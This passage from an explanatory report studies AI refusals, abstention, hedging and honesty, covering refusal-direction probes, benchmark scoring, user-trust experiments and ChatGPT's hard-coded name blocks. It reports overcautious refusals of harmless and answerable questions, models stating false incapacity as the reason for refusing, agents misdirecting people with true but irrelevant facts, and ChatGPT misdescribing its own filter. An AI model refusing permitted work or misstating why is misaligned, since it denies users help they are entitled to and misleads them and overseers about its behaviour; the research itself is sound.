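Across all six models, the safety probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 on knowledge prompts, while the knowledge probes scored only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety prompts. The safety probes did about as well on knowledge refusals as on the refusals they were trained on.

Son and colleagues take this as a sign that safety refusals rely more on the shared part, while knowledge refusals depend more on judging whether the question has an answer. The prompts may explain some of the gap. Those used for knowledge refusals are about things that don't exist or that nobody can verify, so a probe could do very well by detecting unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help with a question about a real neighbour.

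Mahmoud and colleagues found that steering a model towards truth made it less likely to refuse harmful requests, which is also consistent with a shared direction. A developer who adjusts one kind of refusal should expect some effect on the other.

### Deciding first and giving reasons later

Son and colleagues describe refusal as a "commit-then-specify" process, in which the model first commits to refusing and later layers specify whether the reason is a lack of knowledge or a rule.

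They measured how strongly each layer expressed the part specific to knowledge refusals. The two kinds of refusal scored about the same through most of the network but separated sharply in the last few layers. They then checked which words each direction made more likely. The shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

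Adding either direction to a model's activations generally made the model refuse more of the harmless control prompts. The effect was strong in the retrained Llama and weak in the retrained Gemma. In one matched pair of prompts, adding the knowledge-specific part shifted the wording of the refusal towards expressing uncertainty, while adding the safety-specific part shifted it towards mentioning harm.

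If this account is right, the reason in a refusal message may not reliably indicate what triggered the refusal. A user who reads "I don't have enough information" might supply a document and be refused again, because the model had reacted to something that looked unsafe. But Son and colleagues produced the changed reasons artificially and didn't measure how often models give the wrong reason on their own.

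The order of events is also less clear than the name suggests. The gap between the two probes appeared in early layers, so the model already treats the two kinds of prompt differently there. It may form the decision and the grounds for it together, with the grounds showing in its wording only at the end.

### Which training came first

Son and colleagues built their retrained models with CRaFT, the abstention method described earlier, and FalseReject, a safety method that also teaches models to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. The order in which they applied the two methods made a large difference.

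| Model and training | MMLU exam | School maths | Trivia answered correctly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 62.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 26.4% |
| Llama, knowledge first | 61.8% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama, safety first | 46.6% | 35.3% | 42.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, original | 69.0% | 62.6% | 45.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen, knowledge first | 70.5% | 70.1% | 44.8% | 18.2% |
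| Qwen, safety first | 61.5% | 60.2% | 41.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemma, original | 71.2% | 47.6% | 68.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma, knowledge first | 69.6% | 51.8% | 67.5% | 32.4% |
| Gemma, safety first | 60.3% | 45.3% | 43.6% | 84.2% |

When safety training came first, Llama lost almost half its maths score and refused three quarters of the harmless requests. Son and colleagues suggest that early safety training suppresses answers broadly, before knowledge training can make refusal more selective.

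The intermediate results suggest a simpler explanation, that the last training stage matters most. Knowledge training lowered the maths score in all three model families, whether it came first or second. In Llama, it cut the score from 65.5% to 42.3% when applied to the original model, and from 50.3% to 35.3% when applied after safety training. When safety training came last, it reversed the drop, perhaps because it includes many examples of answering harmless requests. A developer who teaches a model to say "I don't know" may therefore need to train it to answer questions afterwards.

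### Saying "I can't" when "I won't" is true

If the reason for a refusal forms late, the wording is worth checking separately. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted refusals from public training data into "cannot" refusals, based on limits to what the model is able to do, and "should not" refusals, based on rules and norms. They found few refusals based on a developer's standing instructions, because most public data sets leave those instructions out. Users are also least able to interpret these refusals, since they usually can't see the instructions either.

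Li and colleagues classified the reasons that models state. Of the 3,200 replies they collected, 77% were refusals, with these reasons:

| Stated reason | Share of refusals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | The request would harm or degrade someone |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that" |
| Policy | 6% | The model's guidelines don't allow it |
| Incapacity | 1% | The model lacks information, access or tools |

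All the requests were harmful, so unwillingness was probably the real reason for nearly all of these refusals. On that assumption, explicit false claims of incapacity were rare, at no more than about 25 in 2,500. That number is uncertain because GPT-5.5 sorted the refusals, and its labels for the stated reason differed from those of human coders in 5 of 77 test cases. Some claims of incapacity may also have been true, since a model asked for the location of an illegal chat group may have no information about one.

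The 23% with no stated reason are harder to judge. Li and colleagues count "I can't help with that" as giving no reason, and they class both "I cannot" and "I won't" as direct refusals. Their figures therefore don't show how often a model said "I cannot" when "I won't" was more accurate. Older models gave most of the unexplained refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its.

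"I can't" isn't always false when a model is unwilling rather than unable to do something. A pharmacist who says "I can't sell you that without a prescription" means that the rules forbid it, and customers understand this. The phrase misleads when the context suggests a lack of ability. If a user asks for a summary of a legal document and the model replies "I can't summarise this", the user may conclude that the file is unreadable and waste time converting it. "I have no information about this person" can't be read as a refusal, so it is false if the model has the information.

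A better study would compare the stated reason with the real one. It could start with Son and colleagues' matched prompts. If a model describes how to find one public phone number but says it has no way to look up another, researchers could suppress the refusal and see whether the number appears.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the assistant to say explicitly when it can't fulfil an instruction, then attempt the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. The rule refers to caveats about privileged information, which may limit how much the model can explain. OpenAI also commits to being transparent with people about the important rules and reasons behind a model's behaviour in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

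Later versions of the Model Spec address the subject more directly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false premises. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October. One of these is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

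By that standard, a model that has a document and says it doesn't is clearly at fault. "I can't help with that" is harder to judge, because it is vague about the reason without stating a false one. More examples might settle such cases, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show how to handle hard cases.

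The Model Spec describes only how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the 2025 version states that models in use don't fully match it. A separate filter could still show users a fixed message saying that the system has no information, even if the model behind it is honest.

### Withholding and degrees of honesty

A simple definition of an honest system is one that never asserts what it doesn't believe. Any refusal meets this definition as long as its wording is true. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that the definition requires too little. In their view, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together.

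For conversation, they build on the philosopher Paul Grice's proposal that speakers cooperate by following four groups of maxims: give as much information as the exchange requires, try to say what is true, be relevant, and be clear. The simple definition covers only part of the second group, so someone can satisfy it and still deceive.

One of their examples is a story about St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past. He said nothing false, but gave them less information than they needed. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues judge him less honest than someone who gave himself up and less dishonest than an outright liar. (They add that the threat to his life would plausibly excuse him.)

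Honesty therefore comes in degrees, and a speaker can fall short in several ways:

- Deliberately giving too little information is a lack of forthrightness.
- Burying the important part under too much information is obfuscation.
- Deliberately giving an irrelevant reply is evasion.

An open refusal seems less serious than any of these, because the user knows that something is missing. A claim filter that silently deletes sentences is closer to the case of Athanasius, whose persecutors didn't know that anything was missing. The user who received two sentences about Helena Brandvold could not have known that the filter had removed a true one about her thesis. The model didn't intend this, so the failure is the developer's. A short note that the system removed some uncertain claims would largely fix it.

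Withholding information isn't always a failure. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client is doing her job honestly, as long as she doesn't mislead the court. A therapist may decline to answer a question that a friend should answer. What honesty requires depends on the speaker's role. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that people use the same chatbot as a research assistant, a doctor and a friend, sometimes in one conversation, so a refusal that suits one role may look evasive in another.

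They add a maxim about what is at stake for the listener. In their example, Norma has read the weather report and reasonably believes that it won't rain. Bob asks her because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. Her evidence is good enough for her own plans, but she shouldn't tell Bob flatly that it will stay dry. If he only wanted to know whether to bring an umbrella on a short walk, she could. A model that followed this maxim would hedge more when an error would do more harm, which a model with a fixed confidence threshold can't do.

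This broader account sets a higher standard of behaviour than the simple definition, but it is much harder to test. An evaluator can check a sentence against a reference book, but deciding whether an answer was as informative as the conversation required means judging its purpose, and reasonable people will disagree. Many people would also hesitate to call even a deliberately rambling answer dishonest.

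### Why an honest system has to represent falsehoods

Some developers might hope to avoid these judgements with a system that simply can't express anything false. Such a system would lose much of what people want from an honest one, because many true and useful statements have false ones inside them:

- Quotation: "The advertisement claimed that radium water cures gout."
- Supposition: "If radium water cured gout, patients who drank it would have fewer attacks."
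- Denial: "It isn't true that radium water cures gout."

Each sentence is acceptable, though it contains the words of a false claim. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it. A speaker can assert, deny or wonder about the same content.

Proof by contradiction requires stating something false and reasoning from it. To prove that √2 is not a fraction, a mathematician starts by supposing that it is, so that √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even and can be written as 2c. Substituting gives b² = 2c², so b is even too. But the numerator and denominator of a fraction in lowest terms can't both be even, so the supposition was false. A filter that scored each line alone would delete the supposition and the equations that follow from it, and the conclusion would no longer have a proof.

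To recognise that a seller is lying about a tonic, a system has to represent the claim, the fact that it is false, and the belief the seller wants to create. A system that can't do this can't warn anyone about the lie, and a liar could more easily use it to pass on false claims.

The idea of a system that can't represent falsehoods is also circular, because some part of the system has to represent a claim to check whether it is false. A factuality classifier, for example, represents thousands of falsehoods in order to score them. If a truthfulness constraint works by checking claims, any inability it creates can therefore apply only to the system's output.

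This argument shows that an honest system must be able to represent falsehoods, but not that it must be able to assert them. A system that was unable to offer a falsehood to the user as true could still pretend to assert one, quote one or suppose one for the sake of argument.

### The case for inability

Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, is already a system of that narrower kind. A user can assume something false and derive consequences from it, but Lean tracks which results depend on the assumption and doesn't certify the assumption itself as a theorem. If its axioms are sound and its core has no bugs, Lean can't certify a false statement, however persuasive the person or AI that wrote the proof.

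Lean also shows why inability can be easier to verify than unwillingness. Every proof has to pass through one small core, so experts need to inspect only that core. To verify that a model is unwilling to lie, they would have to predict its behaviour across an enormous range of situations, including some they can't stage and some the model might recognise as tests.

The advantage shrinks outside mathematics. A person's birthday has no proof that a small program could check, and English rarely marks where a supposition ends. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules of this kind that is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so even in arithmetic, a system that asserts only what it can prove will always withhold some truths.

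Whether inability is harder to corrupt than unwillingness depends on who is trying. A user can't argue with an outside filter, though clever wording may get past it. A model that responds to reasons may also respond to bad ones. A filter offers little protection against someone who controls the computer, since they can switch it off, but unwillingness isn't much safer in that case. Son and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which researchers changed how often a model refused by removing or steering a direction in its activations. Lack of knowledge is the most robust, because removing the refusal doesn't supply the missing fact.

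A system that can't state falsehoods can also still deceive in other ways. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine a detective who can't lie or mislead and wants to get past a lie detector at a flat-earth society. He takes a pill that makes him temporarily believe the earth is flat, says so sincerely, and learns the society's secrets. A rule against asserting what one disbelieves wouldn't stop him, though a rule against asserting what is false would. Neither rule would stop Athanasius, who misled with a true answer.

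Deceiving people with true statements, as Athanasius did, may also be more common than lying. In Taraz and colleagues' experiment with staffing agents, more agents misdirected with true but irrelevant facts than made false claims. A perfect block on false statements would not have stopped the misdirection, and might have led some of the agents that made false claims to misdirect instead.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that "honest" is the right word for a system with no agency. They contrast trust with mere reliance, using the story that Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his walks. If he had slept in, the neighbours would have had no reason to feel betrayed. Similarly, they argue, a pure predictor of the kind that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed could be reliable, like a calculator, but neither honest nor dishonest. They attribute this to its lack of agency rather than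 to an inability to lie, since they allow that a person who is unable to lie convincingly can be honest.

Reliability may be enough for a developer when a program can check every claim, as when a drug dose must match an official table. A fixed block is easy to inspect in such cases and rarely has to account for context. But a conversation that moves between facts, guesses and stories requires the system to handle false content all the time, so the developer has to depend at least partly on a model that can say something false but declines to.

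## Abstention and hedging in released models, and how users respond

Many released models decline some questions without any outside filter, because of how their developers trained or prompted them. Independent testers can't see which methods a developer used, but they can count how often a model is right, is wrong or declines. Together, these counts show whether a model makes fewer errors because it answers more questions correctly or because it declines more of them.

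### Counting declined answers separately

SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024, grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Kalai and colleagues used its 4,326 short questions in the comparisons described earlier. Its summary score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so a model can't score well by answering only a handful of easy questions.

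In September 2025, OpenAI used two models' SimpleQA results to show why accuracy alone is misleading. Kalai and colleagues later ran the same models and found the same pattern, though with somewhat different figures.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| SimpleQA summary score | 30% | 24% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

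o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it does worse on both measures that account for errors. The gap is much larger when each error cancels a right answer.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses that second kind of scoring. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. One of them, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Models have to answer from memory, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

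Another model then grades each reply. If the right answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model would need to check a table counts as not attempted. Two measures follow from these grades:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which matches a confidence threshold of 0.5. A model that declined every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues note that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested, because only three gave more right answers than wrong ones.

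### When a lower hallucination rate isn't better

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it can rise when a model improves. A model that gets 79 out of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9 has a hallucination rate of 12/21, or 57%. If it learns the answer to one of the nine questions it had declined, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, although the model has made no new error.

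This can affect rankings. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The model in the example starts with

10 × 0.79 + 5 × 0.43 ≈ 10.04 points out of 15

and after learning one more answer, it has

10 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.40 = 10.00

It loses a little for knowing more. A model that declined everything would still collect 5 of the 15 points.

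A very low hallucination rate can also come from a model that knows very little. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It must have declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right, which for a model of that size were probably most of the test. A developer who looked only at the hallucination rate would choose this model, even though it probably gives few full answers.

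### The latest figures

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version with 3,000 questions that drops those that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so memorised test questions probably don't explain the results.

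The table compares Fable 5.2 with some earlier models and Gemini 4 Carbon. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Most of the shares of wrong and declined answers are approximate because they were calculated from rounded figures using the two formulas.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
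|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 1.1 | at most 66% | under 5% | at least 32% | 4% |

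Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can be at most 64, because Fable 5.2 holds the top three places in the ranking at different effort settings (how much the model reasons before answering), and the lowest of those three scores is 64. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, Carbon therefore got at most about 66% of the questions right and left about a third or more without a full answer.

Fable 5.2 and Carbon therefore suit different users. If Carbon gets 66% right, Fable gives about 13 more right answers per 100 questions and between 10 and 11 more wrong ones. If a right answer is worth one point, Carbon is better for anyone who loses more than about 1.2 points per error. That threshold rises to about 2.9 points if Carbon gets only 50% right. A lawyer citing cases might prefer Carbon in either case, while someone who can check each answer in a few seconds would probably prefer Fable.

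### Models that improve on both

Some new versions make fewer errors without giving fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not get right, fell from 92% to 51%, and accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. If Astra got 60% of the questions right, for example, it would get about 20% wrong, while Sol would get 56% right and about 40% wrong.

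Sol had a lot of room to improve because it almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that a model which guesses at everything can drop its worst guesses and lose very little.

Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have improved in another way, by replacing wrong answers with right ones instead of refusals. Its share of wrong answers was about 12%, down from about 24% for Fable 5.1, and its share of right answers rose by about the same amount. It declined or partly answered about as many questions as Fable 5.1. The two models took different versions of the test, but the newer version is harder for most models, so the real improvement is probably larger.

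Other updates increased both right and wrong answers. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its net score was level with that of Fable 5. For every 100 questions, it gave about 2 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones than Fable 5. This change helps users if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, and hurts them if it does more.

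The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's net score rose by 7 points over Opus 4.8's, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Both could rise only if accuracy also rose. If Opus 4.8 got between 40% and 60% of the questions right, the formulas for these two measures imply that Opus 5 gave 8 to 10 more right answers per 100 questions, and 1 to 3 more wrong ones. Reporting only the hallucination rate would make this update look much worse than it was.

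So a lower error rate doesn't always mean fewer answers. In these examples, the large improvements came from models that had more knowledge or had previously guessed when they were likely to be wrong. Developers gain less from adding caution to a model that already withholds its least reliable guesses, and Gemini 4 Carbon may be such a model.

### Declining the right questions

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model that declines one either doesn't know the answer or is too cautious. Real users also ask questions that have no answer or leave out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 data sets that include such questions, for example ones with false premises.

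Larger models were barely better at declining to answer. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average, and performance fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of this training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution, but their answers often leave this out. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

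*Know2Guess* (2026) mixes such questions with answerable ones, so it can also detect needless refusals. The table shows its results for four models with downloadable weights. Qwen3-8B's accuracy is calculated from its overall score.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Declined questions it should decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 33% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 36% | 100% |
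| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44% | 4% | 94% |

Qwen3-8B never answered a question it should have declined, but it also declined more than a third of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B, which is newer and only slightly larger, answered far more of the answerable questions correctly and still declined 92% of those it should have. Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem from Qwen3-8B. It declined only 11% of the questions it should have, and it answered 41% of the answerable ones correctly.

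*Know2Guess* calls it "unnecessary abstention" when a model declines an answerable question. The term is a little too harsh, because a model can't always answer such a question correctly. Qwen3-8B declined 36% of the answerable questions but would have gotten some of them wrong, so it lost fewer right answers than the figure suggests.

The smallest Qwen model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave policy refusals in about two thirds of its replies, as if the questions broke a rule. A user who got such a reply to a harmless factual question would have no reason to think that the model didn't know the answer.

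*KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks models to describe people, places and other entities, gives an example of a model that made fewer errors than another by abstaining, without giving fewer good descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama often declined to answer while Gemma guessed.

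However, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in that test. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells the user where to find reliable information. If asked about the chemist Helena Brandvold, for example, the model could suggest the archives of a university in Bergen. This would help a user with time to search, but not one who wanted an immediate answer.

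### Why version comparisons don't isolate a constraint

OpenAI may have changed the training data, model size, rewards for abstaining and much else between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Any of these changes could have lowered the hallucination rate, so crediting the improvement to a truthfulness constraint would be a mistake. Outsiders can rarely test the same model with and without a given constraint.

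Some tested products use more than one model. When a request to Claude Fable 5 triggers safety rules, Anthropic passes it to an older model. In its June test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Fable 5. The current scores for Fable 5.2 also include answers from a fallback model.

Testers differ in how they score refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis kept the fallback answers, while Vals AI published one set of scores with them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A low score on those subjects could therefore result from a safety rule, whether or not the model knew the answers.

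Scores can also vary with a model's effort setting. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes OpenAI's disclaimer that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". If a developer picks the best setting separately for each test, no single setting gives users all of the advertised results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also told Fortune that GPT-6 Astra's system card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly.

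Released models could also guess more in ordinary conversations than these figures suggest, because the AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to admit ignorance that most chatbot users don't give. They may depend on such an instruction less than the model Wang and colleagues trained, however.

### Whether hedges track errors

These tests measure abstention much better than hedging. Jackson and colleagues count a reply as not attempted only if it gives no answer, so if 28.0 is incorrect, "probably 28.0, but I'm not certain" would be marked wrong just as "28.0" would. The prompt also asks for only the answer, which leaves little room for hedging.

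Hedges are useful only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, which a count of hedges doesn't measure. Two models might each give 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. If one hedges 30 answers, including 16 of the wrong ones, its hedged answers are wrong 53% of the time and its unhedged ones 6% of the time, so the user knows which to check. If the other hedges 90 answers at random, its hedged and unhedged answers are both wrong about 20% of the time, so its hedges don't help the user decide which to check.

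*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that models seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted, even when they were wrong. When prompted to state their confidence, the models were overconfident, and on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compared how decisively a model worded each answer with how consistently it gave that answer. The measure penalises both too much and too little hedging, and the models scored poorly on it.

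Both studies are old for this field, and developers have since trained models to decline far more often. The abstention figures for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 can't show whether that training also made hedges more informative.

### How users react to doubt and refusal

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI hedged in the first person, such as with "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

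A small difference in wording may determine whether a hedge works. A claim filter that adds "reportedly" to doubtful sentences uses an impersonal hedge, which readers may easily overlook.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, people judged more accurately whether the answers were right.

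If a developer adds three paragraphs of qualifications to make an answer safer, some readers might take the length as a sign of care and trust the answer more. This is only a possibility, because Steyvers and colleagues tested longer explanations rather than longer caveats. The evidence better supports a short first-person hedge next to the doubtful claim.

Refusals can irritate users, and their wording affects how much. Wester and colleagues (2024) compared several refusal styles in *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*. Participants found a brief refusal with no reason the most frustrating and least useful, and they generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else the model could do. These findings support the advice in *KGHaluBench* and count against refusal triggers that replace every blocked answer with the same short message.

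### Trust in assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that users often won't learn from experience which assistants to trust. Developers might hope for such learning because users would then need fewer hedges and refusals. The paper reports four experiments in which people took advice from a language model.

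Participants first answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options. They then discussed five of them with an advisor and could change their answers. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. It was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and was allowed to invent information. In the first four conversations, one group's advisor always argued for the right answer and another group's always argued for the wrong one. Some experiments also had an advisor that was right half the time.

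In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often the advisor persuaded the participant, depending on the advisor's record and on whether participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation. The figures for the third experiment exclude participants who saw only a one-line hint.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
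|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | 38% | 48% |

The participant counts for the first two experiments include those whose advisor had been right half the time. The difference in the last row is too small to be reliable evidence that people preferred the advisor that had been wrong.

People learned to distrust the bad advisor when they received feedback, but without it, four wrong answers in a row had no measurable effect on the advisor's persuasiveness. The third experiment is a more demanding test than the first two because participants had answered its fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. In the first two, participants were unsure of their answers, and in the first, about 40% would have switched by chance.

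The conversations also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

Participants could partly tell when the advisor was wrong. On the first question in the first two experiments, which they usually felt sure about, the advisor changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the fifth question, where they were unsure, this difference disappeared. This is a problem for chatbot users, who mostly ask about things they don't already know. In the second experiment, participants whose advisor had always been wrong rated it as making more mistakes than those whose advisor had always been right, but they followed its advice just as often.

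The argument seems to have been part of the problem. In the third experiment, some of the 420 participants saw only a line stating which answer was correct. They changed their answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% after a conversation. A fluent explanation can therefore make a wrong answer more persuasive, as Steyvers and colleagues' results on length suggest.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using 386 people recruited online, some of whom played the advisor. All participants received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. GPT-5 was more persuasive from the first conversation, before anyone knew its record. Jones and colleagues think people mostly start with high trust in AI advice and lose it when they see errors, rather than starting wary and learning to trust it.

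The advisors in these experiments were worse than ordinary assistants, since they argued for whatever answer they were assigned and had no reason to hedge. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students, and the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyday use. But the lack of feedback is realistic, because someone who asks when an obscure chemist died may never find out that the answer was wrong, or that a filter deleted the right one.

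A general warning was not enough to protect people either. The instructions told participants that the advisor might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically about its advice. Without feedback, the advisor that had been wrong every time still changed the minds of 89% of participants in the second experiment. Many chatbots display a similar notice under every conversation. Like a hedge on every sentence, the notice is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users tell them apart.

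## Cases of hard-coded blocks in public products

Testers who count refusals usually can't tell which mechanism caused them, but a few blocks in public products were crude enough for users to figure out roughly how they worked. The best-known block stopped ChatGPT from writing certain people's names.

### Brian Hood's complaint

In 2005 Brian Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. He discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. By early 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, and members of the public were telling him that ChatGPT named him as one of the people guilty of the bribery, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). Hood told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that the chatbot would write five or six paragraphs, some entirely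 correct, and then add that he had spent 30 months in jail.

Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the first step towards a defamation claim. By his account, the company ignored it, then replied after several reminders by pointing to a disclaimer on its website. OpenAI later corrected the updated version of ChatGPT, so its users could learn that Hood was the whistleblower, but users of the older version who asked about his past got only an error message.

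Reports differ on how the dispute ended. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) describes a quiet settlement and cites Hood's lawyer. Hood said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo Australia that he never launched court action, and gave cost as a major reason. Wilding (2024) adds that he would have struggled to prove that enough people had read the false text. An informal agreement without a lawsuit would be consistent with most of this. Both accounts say that OpenAI removed the false statements or agreed to remove them.

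### What users saw in late 2024

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, erase it and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). The chat then ended. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that this also happened if the name appeared anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a long conversation. It also reports that two law professors' names had the same effect. Other users soon found three more names that did.

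Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names that halted ChatGPT caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which developers use to build its models into their own software. This is good evidence that the models could write the names and that a separate filter in ChatGPT blocked them.

After OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer", reporters asked ChatGPT why it hadn't been able to say the name. It replied that it could normally mention any name not connected to something harmful or private, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). That was misleading at best, since the names of a mayor, a news anchor and two law professors still produced errors. ChatGPT seems to have had no information about the filter. A truthfulness constraint can so lead a system to make false statements about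 itself, even if its developer never wrote a misleading refusal message.

### People who share a name

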